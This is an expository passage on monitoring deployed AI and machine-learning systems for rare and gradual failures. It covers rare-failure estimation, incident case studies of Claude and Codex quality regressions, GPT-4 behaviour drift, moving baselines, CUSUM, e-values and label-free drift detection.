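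Teams can also use strata to get a better overall estimate from the same number of labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a method that samples each stratum in proportion to its size and, within it, favours the cases the model is most likely to get wrong, such as those where it is unsure. With 100 labels on a collection of handwritten digits, random sampling had about nine times the mean squared error of this method. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, for example, random sampling had 1.65 times the error. Proportional sampling gives a group with 1% of the traffic only 1% of the labels, so a team that cares about such a small group has to oversample it.

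Failures can cluster in groups of inputs that nobody would think to define. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took simple maths problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, a juggler has a number of balls, some of them golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b on this problem, at its low reasoning setting, came from versions in which that fraction was 2/7. In one answer, it calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. The researchers found this pattern because they could run every version of the problem, which is impossible with open-ended conversation.

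Small changes in wording can also affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested, and the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. A tester who tried only the original wording would have judged the model very safe on this question.

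### What each remedy leaves uncovered

Running more tests is the simplest remedy, and it requires no guess about where the failures are. But the number of tests needed rises quickly as failures become rarer. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes ten million runs. Somebody also has to judge all the results. More tests from the same source also cannot reveal failures on inputs that the source does not contain.

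Deliberate oversampling takes fewer tests. The tester tries risky inputs more often than they occur in use, then weights each result by that type of input's real frequency divided by its frequency in the sample. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, oversampled add-ons with scripts. These made up 11.5% of the full collection but 40% of the sample, so each counted for 0.115/0.40, or 0.29. After this and a similar correction for where the add-ons came from, the share with a vulnerability fell from 38.7% to 27.3%. An automated scan of the whole collection gave 26.1%.

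Importance sampling applies the same idea to language models. Kim and colleagues had an algorithm learn which numbers in a maths problem tended to cause failures, and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. Angell and colleagues oversampled outputs instead of inputs, altering a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

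The correction depends on how well the altered model oversamples failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the estimate can miss a kind of harmful answer altogether if the altered model rarely writes it, and that the estimate becomes very noisy if a few failures carry most of the weight. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. Their method still depends on recognising such answers early.

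In adversarial search, people or programs try to break the system, without estimating how often failures occur. This is the best way to find an edge case that ordinary traffic has not yet reached. But it can turn up failures too contrived for any user to trigger, and Jones and colleagues note that it can miss real ones by attacking in the wrong place. When a search finds nothing, how strongly this suggests the model is safe depends on how well the search distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so failing to break a model is nine times as likely if the model is safe. If the team instead breaks 85% of safe models, the ratio falls to 1.5.

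In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) try to find rare behaviours as effectively as a search does while also estimating their probability. Their method uses a series of increasingly severe thresholds. If one prompt in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and one in ten of those passes the third, then the most severe behaviour has a probability of one in 1,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution built with a second language model, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different one. They therefore offer the figures for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

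## Why gradual and intermittent degradation goes unnoticed

A failure can affect many users and still go unnoticed if it builds up slowly or comes and goes. Degradation is sudden if quality drops in one step and stays down, gradual if quality declines over days or weeks, and intermittent if the problem appears only at some times or in some requests. A sudden drop is the easiest to see because the figures change noticeably from one day to the next, while in a gradual decline the daily change is small.

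Periodic checks can miss an intermittent fault by chance. Suppose a fault is active for one hour a day, and a team runs one quick check a day at a random time. Each check misses the fault with probability 23/24, so the chance that 30 daily checks all miss it is (23/24)^30, or about 28%. If the fault occurs only at the busiest hour and the check always runs at night, the check will never detect it.

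Many real cases are both gradual and intermittent. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes data that change smoothly from data in which an old and a new kind mix for a while. Faults in AI services often follow the second pattern, with each answer either normal or broken and the share of broken answers growing.

### Where the change comes from

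The change can lie in the inputs, in the model's weights, or in the software around the model.

OpenAI investigated its programming agent, Codex, in October 2025 after users complained that it had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. The investigation found no single large cause, but changed inputs were part of the explanation. Users were connecting more tools to Codex, and a growing share of sessions ran long enough to need compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. The team also found small faults, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

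Changes to a model's weights are hard for outsiders to detect because its public name can stay the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of "deepseek-chat", a name the Chinese developer DeepSeek has used since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. The paper examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model it was serving was the one described in its safety evaluations.

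The software around the model includes default settings and caches (stores of text that the system has already processed), as well as the prompts, routing, tools and filters. Abraham and Bucknall point out that many changes happen in this software, while governance rules focus mainly on the weights. An investigation can also miss such changes. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer named Fitch, a security change released on 1 October 2025 altered the settings that Codex passed to other programs. It produced no obvious error message and affected only some set-ups. OpenAI's investigation, published on 31 October, did not find this fault, and Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026.

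*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) distinguishes temporary fluctuations in performance from silent updates, which can change a model's behaviour permanently. The two can look the same when performance first drops, so a company that builds on someone else's model may not know whether waiting will help.

### Three overlapping bugs in August 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic accidentally began sending 0.8% of requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, misdirected many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misdirected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

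By then there were two more bugs. On 25 August, a configuration error on one type of chip occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or write obvious syntax errors in code. Within a day, new code for choosing each next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The fault sometimes discarded the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had solved the underlying problem. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

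Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open the investigation that found the bugs until late August. It deployed the fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

The company says the delay was partly because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a programming agent that writes a syntax error can read the error message and correct the line. The task still counts as a success, although the user has waited longer.

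Sampling noise can hide a small drop in quality. Suppose that correctly routed requests succeed 80% of the time and misrouted ones only 40%. Misrouting 0.8% of requests then lowers the overall success rate by 0.32 percentage points. A test of 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it cannot detect this drop. The company would need about 62,500 tasks to cut the standard error to half the size of the drop. When 16% of requests are misrouted, the drop is 6.4 points. A test of 1,000 tasks would detect that, but only if the tasks passed through the faulty router during the hours when misrouting was that high.

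Users' reports were also contradictory. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each and 0.8% are misrouted. If each request is misrouted independently, about 55% of users get at least one bad answer, but only about 1% get more than three. If the routing is completely sticky, eight users get only bad answers and the other 992 get none. The average is the same in both cases, but the eight users will find it hard to convince anyone that there is a problem.

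Privacy controls slowed the investigation further by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to that day's load balancing change.

### Three product changes in spring 2026

In March 2026 users began to complain about Claude Code again. This time three changes to the product caused the problems, while the model's weights and the servers that ran it worked normally.

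In the earliest change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April. The company had detected the loss in its evaluations but misjudged how much it would matter to users.

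The caching bug of 26 March, which made Claude Code keep dropping its earlier reasoning after an idle hour, was much harder to find, and tracing its cause took more than a week. The bug also made the system reprocess text that would normally have stayed in its cache, which Anthropic believes used up customers' allowances faster. It therefore led to complaints about both forgetfulness and usage limits, which seemed unrelated. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version.

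The prompt line of 16 April set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in the model's final answer. Staff found the 3% loss only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each.

The timing of the three problems added to the confusion. Between 26 March and 7 April, a user could be affected by both the lower effort setting and the caching bug. Both were gone after 10 April, and the prompt line followed on 16 April. A user who complained throughout was right each time, but the complaints had different causes.

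### Would the first set of fixes have caught the second set of faults?

After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy. These measures suit the 2025 bugs well because continuous evaluations through the real router can detect misrouting. A simple test for unexpected characters, which the company also added, can detect stray Thai text.

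More sensitive evaluations fit the 2026 faults less well. They would probably have caught the prompt line if staff had run them on prompt changes, since a broader set of evaluations did catch it later. They would not have prevented the change to the default effort, because the company already knew that the change lowered intelligence slightly.

Continuous evaluations would probably have missed the caching bug. Most automated tests start a new session, and the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour and then continued for several turns. Tests sent directly to the model would have looked normal, because the fault was in Claude Code. Better tools for investigating reports had the best chance of finding it, since users' reports led Anthropic to the causes. The 2025 fixes may also have helped narrow the search, as the company says it could immediately confirm that its model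 servers were unaffected.

Anthropic made new promises in April 2026. It will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, which would very likely have caught the prompt line. More staff will use the exact public version, though this might not have been enough to find the caching bug, since tests of that version had missed it. It will also add waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce intelligence.

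The company is also improving its automated code reviewer. When staff gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code along with the related code, it found the caching bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but staff already knew the code contained a bug, and the test does not show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on working code.

Each set of fixes targeted the layer that had just failed. A better approach is to list every layer that can change, including defaults, caches and prompts, and check that at least one test would detect a fault in each. Doing this for Claude Code would have revealed that no test resumed an idle session.

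### How often people notice before monitors do

In both episodes, users noticed the problem before the company's monitoring detected it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how common this is. It compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with an equal number from its other cloud services.

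| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to limit the damage (in the study's own units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

A false alarm here is a reported incident that turned out not to be real, so the monitors' precision was 89.0% for generative AI and 96.2% for other services. Lowering a monitor's threshold usually reduces missed failures but increases false alarms. The first row and the last three together show that the monitors for generative AI did worse on both, which suggests that different thresholds would not have been enough and that the monitors were measuring the wrong things.

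One monitor in the study raises an incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. Like other error rates, this one doesn't count bad answers that arrive without an error. Among the severe incidents that the researchers read closely, 14.5% involved such poor or inappropriate outputs, or filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless requests. Chen, Yan and colleagues note that users often had to report these incidents.

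The comparison is not entirely fair to generative AI because about 46% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and new services tend to have immature monitoring. The data come from one company and end in early 2024, so the gap may have narrowed. However, the study could not count failures that neither a monitor nor a person detected, so monitors may have missed a larger share of all failures than 38.3%.

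### Evaluation blindness

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally describes failures that monitoring misses. Let M be the set of measurements in use and s the state of the system. Then δ(s, M) equals 1 if at least one measurement in M falls outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise. A failure exhibits evaluation blindness if the system is failing but δ(s, M) = 0.

Let M* be the set of every measurement a team could build from the signals the system produces. If δ(s, M) = 0 but δ(s, M*) = 1, the blindness is incidental, because a suitable monitor was possible but nobody had installed it. If δ(s, M*) = 0, the blindness is structural, and no analysis of the existing signals would help.

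The caching bug was an incidental case, because a test could have caught it by leaving a session idle for an hour, continuing it, and counting how much of the earlier reasoning remained. Ordinary logs also contained clues. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that the assistant had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match the causes it identified.

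A structural case might arise when someone asks a chatbot about a headache and forgets to mention a recent fall. The advice suits the description, the user thanks the chatbot and leaves, and the record looks like a good conversation. A better grader would not help, because the record doesn't mention the fall. The operator would need another source of information, such as a follow-up call.

The distinction helps a team decide whether to analyse its existing data better or collect new data, but it can be hard to apply. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in a software library for training language models, which corrupted training while the usual charts looked healthy. But Bajaj also says that auditing certain ratios the program calculates during training would have revealed the bug, which makes the blindness incidental by the paper's own definition.

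The evidence on how often such failures occur is weak. Bajaj collected 50 incidents, of which 14 are synthetic composites based on anonymised company failures. Of the 36 real ones, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and someone discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Even a random sample of 36 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. This sample was also not random, because it came from sources such as court records, regulators' files and press reports, which are more likely to cover failures that went unnoticed long enough to do serious harm.

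The labels are also open to doubt. Bajaj decided which incidents were silent, and a second person checked 20 of the incidents only for the type of failure. That person had also written one of the papers Bajaj cites. Five of the 19 silent cases are failures of evaluation itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that category, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. One of the 36 incidents, the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, involved an accounting system from 1999 that was not AI. The 53% figure is therefore best read as a sign that silent failures are not unusual, but it is weak evidence of how often they occur.

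### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Measurements can also make a harmless change look like a decline. In 2023, many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. Between the March and June 2023 versions, the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

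Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the researchers had measured behaviour (what a model does in response to a particular prompt), not capability (what it can do). A model can keep a capability but stop displaying it when given the old prompt.

The programming result supports them. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the automatic judge rejected anything that was not code. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text, June's score rose to 70% while March's stayed at 52%, so GPT-4 had become better at these problems. But software that ran the answers directly would still have broken, and a company using it would also have been right to complain.

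The dispute over prime numbers is harder to settle. The first version of the study tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor also tested composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". With only primes in the test, that change looked like a collapse in ability.

The revised study added 500 composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. But it drew them at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that labelled those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. On Narayanan and Kapoor's harder test, which left out numbers with small factors, all the versions did about equally badly. The March version may therefore have relied largely on easy checks. The June version did not follow the instruction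 to reason step by step, and its average answer fell from 638 characters to 4. That was a real change in behaviour, but neither test shows that GPT-4 had ever been good at recognising primes.

OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. In a July 2023 statement quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the company said that most metrics had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". Average scores can hide such declines. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, as the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

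A monitor should therefore compare versions question by question as well as on average. Scoring each answer twice, once as delivered and once after removing harmless formatting, also helps. If only the first score falls, changing the prompt or the software that reads the answers will probably fix the problem. If both fall, the model may have lost an ability, although a different prompt might bring it back.

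### Baselines that follow the decline

All these comparisons depend on the baseline. Many monitors compare the latest data with the recent past, because older data go out of date. This works well for sudden changes, but a slow decline becomes part of the baseline.

Suppose 95% of a system's answers are correct at launch, and that share falls by 0.7 percentage points a week. Two monitors each send an alert if the share drops by 2 points or more. One compares each week with the previous week, and the other compares each week with the launch.

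| Weeks since launch | Correct answers | Fall since previous week | Fall since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 92.9% | 0.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 88.0% | 0.7 points | 7.0 points |
| 20 | 81.0% | 0.7 points | 14.0 points |

The monitor with the fixed baseline raises an alert in week 3, but the one with the moving baseline never does, even though nearly one answer in five is wrong by week 20. In general, if quality falls by r a week and the moving baseline is always k weeks old, the measured difference stays at r × k however long the decline lasts, so the monitor never raises an alert if r × k is below the threshold.

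Smoothing the baseline does not solve the problem. If the team averages the old baseline with the new figure each week, the gap between the baseline and the latest data settles at 1.4 points, still too small to trigger the alert.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a moving baseline to look for changes in 189 online model services. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each service a single letter and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible first words of its reply. They compared the latest 24 samples with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if the difference was far larger than its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes that the companies had not announced. The companies they asked either did not reply or would not give details.

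This method requires few resources and is very sensitive to sudden changes. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single small step of further training. But it could miss a model that changed slightly every day, because the reference data and the threshold would shift along with the model.

A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, since harmless changes accumulate too. After a year, customers may be asking about different products, and that alone may trigger constant alerts. The team then has to tolerate the false alarms or raise the threshold, which makes real failures harder to detect. The same trade-off appears in quantum cryptography. *Q-TRACE* (2026) describes a system that uses both kinds of baseline to detect attacks on encrypted links. An attack that builds up slowly enough can evade the comparisons with recent data, but the fixed comparisons eventually detect it.

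AI developers can likewise compare live traffic with the previous week's to find sudden faults. They can also run the same set of prompts every week and compare the results with those from launch. Because the prompts never change, changes in what customers ask cannot explain a drop in the scores. The fixed prompts will not reveal failures on new kinds of questions, so the comparison with live traffic is still needed.

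Release decisions can also create a moving baseline. A team that tests each new version only against the previous one might accept a 1% loss as too small to matter. After ten such updates, the system would be almost 10% worse than at launch, even though every version had passed its test.

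## How anomaly detection works and what it can miss

Anomaly detection supplies rules for deciding when new data differ from a baseline by more than chance would explain. Without such rules, a baseline is of little use. An anomaly is an observation, or a change in a stream of observations, that is improbable given a stated baseline, so the same event can be an anomaly under one baseline but not under another. For example, a thousand questions about tax returns in one hour would be an anomaly compared with an average week, but not compared with the last week before the filing deadline.

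### Odd cases, changed inputs and worse results

Anomaly detection covers three tasks, which Leest and colleagues define as separate activities. Out-of-distribution detection flags a single input that lies far from the training data. Drift detection flags a change in the inputs as a whole. Performance monitoring flags a rise in the share of wrong answers. The tasks are separate because each kind of anomaly can occur without the other two, for example in a model that detects lung cancer in hospital scans.

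Suppose one patient's heart is on the right side of the chest. A detector that measures distance from the training data would flag the scan, but the mix of patients has not changed, and the model may well read the scan correctly.

Suppose the hospital opens a clinic for younger smokers, and the average patient's age falls by five years. No single scan is unusual, but the inputs as a whole have shifted. If the model is equally accurate on younger and older patients' scans, its overall accuracy stays the same.

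Suppose a new guideline lowers the size at which a spot on the lung needs a follow-up scan. The scans look the same as before, but the model still applies the old guideline, so more of its recommendations are wrong. Statisticians call this concept drift.

Only performance monitoring measures the harm directly, but it needs ground truth labels. Teams can detect odd inputs and shifts in the input distribution without labels, so they often monitor those instead and hope that failures will coincide with either.

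### Comparing two samples

The basic tool for detecting a shift is the two-sample test. The hospital can use one to check whether its patients' ages have changed since launch.

1. It takes a baseline sample, such as the ages of 500 patients from before launch, and a recent sample of 500.
2. It adopts the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution.
3. It computes a statistic that measures how far apart the samples are, such as the difference between the average ages. Say this is 2.5 years.
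4. It pools the 1,000 ages, deals them at random into two new groups of 500, and computes the difference again. Several thousand repetitions show how large a difference chance alone produces.
5. It calculates the p-value, which is the share of these shuffles with a difference of at least 2.5 years. If this is below a chosen limit, often 5%, the hospital rejects the null hypothesis.

The limit in the last step is the test's false alarm rate. The choice of statistic determines which changes the test can find. For example, a test that compares average ages would miss the change if the hospital gained equal numbers of very young and very old patients, because the average would stay the same. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions, could detect that change.

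*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* proposes a fixed sequence of such tests for medical AI that makes predictions. The hospital tests whether the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than it can accept, and if so, it looks for the patients most affected. With M₀ for accuracy before deployment, M₁ for accuracy now, and τ for the largest acceptable fall, the hypotheses of the performance test are:

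H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  and  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The margin τ matters because a large enough sample makes any difference statistically significant, even a fall of a tenth of a point, which is too small to matter to doctors. Suppose the hospital will accept a fall of 2 points. The model classified 90% of 500 scans correctly before launch and now classifies 85% of another 500 correctly. This 5-point fall exceeds the margin by 3 points, but its standard error is 2.1 points. If the true fall were exactly 2 points, a fall of at least 5 points would occur about 7.5% of the time, so the hospital cannot yet reject H₀ at the 5% level. With the same percentages and 1,000 scans in each sample, the p-value would be about 2%, and the hospital could reject H₀.

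The proposal also includes a test for declines in accuracy that don't show up in the average. It marks each prediction as right or wrong, then compares the joint distribution of patients' characteristics and these marks before and after deployment. If accuracy rises by 5 percentage points for patients under 60 and falls by 5 points for an equal number of older patients, overall accuracy stays the same, but the joint distribution changes.

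The paper makes a good case against the alternatives. Models that keep retraining themselves on new data need frequent labels and leave no fixed version to audit. Bayesian methods for finding change points need prior probabilities that hospitals rarely have, and methods that monitor a model's prediction sets tend to warn only after those sets have widened. But in the proposed sequence, if the performance test runs only after the shift test has found something, a change that the shift test misses is never checked for harm. A hospital that has labels should run the performance test even when the shift test finds nothing.

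This position paper offers a framework and a list of open problems, but no evidence that the framework works in hospitals. It also leaves out language models. Statistical tests lose power when the data have many dimensions, as text does, and language models add further problems because their outputs are random and sometimes made up.

### Why daily tests raise false alarms

A test's 5% false alarm rate applies to a single run. If a team runs the test on fresh data every day for 30 days and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Over a year, the team should expect about 18 false alarms. Retesting all the accumulated data each day does not help, because chance fluctuations will eventually cross a fixed 5% limit if the team keeps testing.

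The team could lower the significance threshold for each test, but then real declines take longer to detect. Anytime-valid methods work better because they let the team check the results as often as it likes and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. Many use e-values, which are easiest to understand as winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis.

Suppose a chatbot normally fails in 1% of conversations, and the team worries that the rate has risen to 3%. The team starts with an imaginary stake of $1. After each conversation, it multiplies the stake by the probability of the result at a 3% failure rate, divided by its probability at 1%. A failure triples the stake (0.03/0.01), and a success shrinks it by about 2% (0.97/0.99). If the true rate is still 1%, the expected stake stays at $1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20.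 The team can therefore check the stake after every conversation and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the true rate is 3%, the stake typically reaches $20 after about 230 conversations.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values in this way to monitor language models continuously with a fixed set of prompts. The digital health proposal recommends related methods, SAFFRON and e-BH, for hospitals that run many monitors at once. Both methods limit the share of alarms that are false.

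The simple bet is slow to detect a failure that follows a long period of good performance. After 1,000 normal conversations, the stake will typically have shrunk to about a hundredth of a cent. If the failure rate then rises to 3%, the team needs about 930 conversations to reach $20 instead of 230, because it first has to win back the earlier losses.

### Adding up small drops

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this problem by never letting the evidence fall below zero. E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and quality engineers have used it ever since. Suppose a grader checks 400 conversations a day and passes 80% of them on average. Sampling alone then gives the daily score a standard deviation of 2 points. The team converts each day's score x into a standardised drop, (80 − x)/2, and updates a running sum S:

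Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (80 − xₜ)/2 − 0.25)

The detector raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds 8. Subtracting an allowance of 0.25 at each step makes the sum drift downwards as long as the system is normal. If the first three scores are 79, 78 and 81, the sum goes from 0 to 0.25, then to 1, and back to 0.25.

If quality falls by 1 point, or half a standard deviation, and stays there, the sum rises by an average of 0.25 a day and the alarm comes after about 29 days. A team that raises an alarm only when a single day's score falls to 74, which is 3 standard deviations below the mean, would wait about 160 days. The comparison is fair because each method gives a false alarm about once in 740 days.

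| Lasting fall in the score | Average wait with the 3-standard-deviation rule | Average wait with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 740 days | 740 days |
| 0.5 points | 340 days | 84 days |
| 1 point | 160 days | 29 days |
| 2 points | 44 days | 11 days |
| 6 points | 2 days | 3 days |

CUSUM detects small falls much faster because it adds up evidence across days, while the threshold rule judges each day's score separately. The threshold rule is slightly faster for very large falls, so it makes sense to run both, with slightly stricter settings to keep the combined false alarm rate down. CUSUM also helps to find the cause of a decline. The last day the sum was at zero is an estimate of when the decline began, which the team can compare with its list of recent changes.

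These figures are correct only if the daily scores are independent and normally distributed, their standard deviation is constant, and the team knows the true baseline mean. The last assumption matters most. A baseline average taken from 16 days has a standard error of half a point. If the true mean is 79.5 and the team believes it is 80, the sum no longer drifts downwards, and false alarms occur about every 84 days instead of every 740. Weekly patterns can also cause false alarms. If scores dip every weekend because people ask different questions, the team should compare each Saturday's score with those from earlier Saturdays.

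CUSUM makes false alarms rare on average, while the e-value method makes it likely that none ever occurs. CUSUM's weaker guarantee is usually the better choice for a service that runs for years and can investigate an occasional alarm.

### Monitoring without labels

All of this assumes that a person or grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. Without labels marking the correct answers, a team can still check whether the model is working on cases for which its training gives no clear answer. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by measuring disagreement among slightly different models that all fit the same training data. These models mostly agree on familiar cases, where the data constrain their answers, but can differ on unfamiliar ones.

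Their algorithm, D3M, works in three stages.

1. **Train.** The last layer of a classifier learns a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single set. Drawing from this distribution gives alternative predictions without training more models.
2. **Calibrate.** The team takes a batch of familiar cases and draws many sets of alternative predictions. For each set, it computes the share of cases on which the alternative differs from the model's usual answer, and it records the highest share. It repeats this with many batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
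3. **Deploy.** The team does the same with a batch of new, unlabelled cases. With a false alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm if the highest disagreement falls in the top 10% of the values from calibration.

The second and third stages work without labels, and the third also works without the training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep on every device.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets on which models do get worse. The first contains heart disease records from different hospitals. The second, CIFAR-10.1, is a newer collection of everyday photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10. The third, Camelyon17, contains microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals. The table gives the share of trials in which D3M raised an alarm, with the standard deviation across ten runs.

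| Dataset | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% ± 19 | 25% ± 28 | 69% ± 33 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% ± 10 | 45% ± 10 | 74% ± 12 |
| Camelyon17 | 89% ± 20 | 93% ± 5 | 99% ± 2 |

With 50 cases, the strongest rival, Detectron, scored 82%, 83% and 96%, but it needs the training data and has to retrain models during monitoring. The heart disease results are too noisy to rely on. Detection appears to fall as the number of cases rises from 10 to 20, which can only be chance, and with a standard deviation of 33 points, one run might detect nearly every failure and another barely a third. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming and say the method needs careful tuning.

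They also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, and ran it on later records in half-year steps. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few false alarms, fewer than the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients of other ages, performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the drop about as well as the other methods. Hospitals want a monitor that raises an alarm when performance falls and rarely does otherwise, but these results come from one dataset.

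D3M's mathematical guarantees apply only to questions with two possible answers, and only to an idealised version that searches all suitable alternative models instead of sampling a few. With enough training data, this version's false alarm rate is barely above the chosen level. Given enough new cases, it also detects a harmful shift with high probability, as long as the greatest possible disagreement is larger on the new data than on the old. Some harmful shifts do not meet that condition, and collecting more cases does not help detect them.

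The guarantees also hold only if the correct answers stay the same. The new guideline on lung scans changes the correct answers but not the scans or the model's outputs, so the amount of disagreement stays the same. No method that uses only inputs and outputs could detect such a change. Disagreement also measures uncertainty rather than error, so if all the alternative models make the same mistake, they will agree.

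### Graders and clusters for language models

Unlike D3M, which chooses from a fixed list of answers, a chatbot can write anything, so its daily score is usually the share of live conversations in a random sample that a grader marks as failures.

Scores from different periods are comparable only if the grader stays the same. In their study of ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues used the same graders, with the same instructions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, before and after release. A team that upgrades its grader should run the new version on old conversations, or it may mistake a change in the grader for a change in the system.

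Their data also show that a baseline can be unsteady. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from edits to the system prompt rather than noise. Still, a team that based its standard deviation on sampling error alone, as in the CUSUM example, would get far too many alarms.

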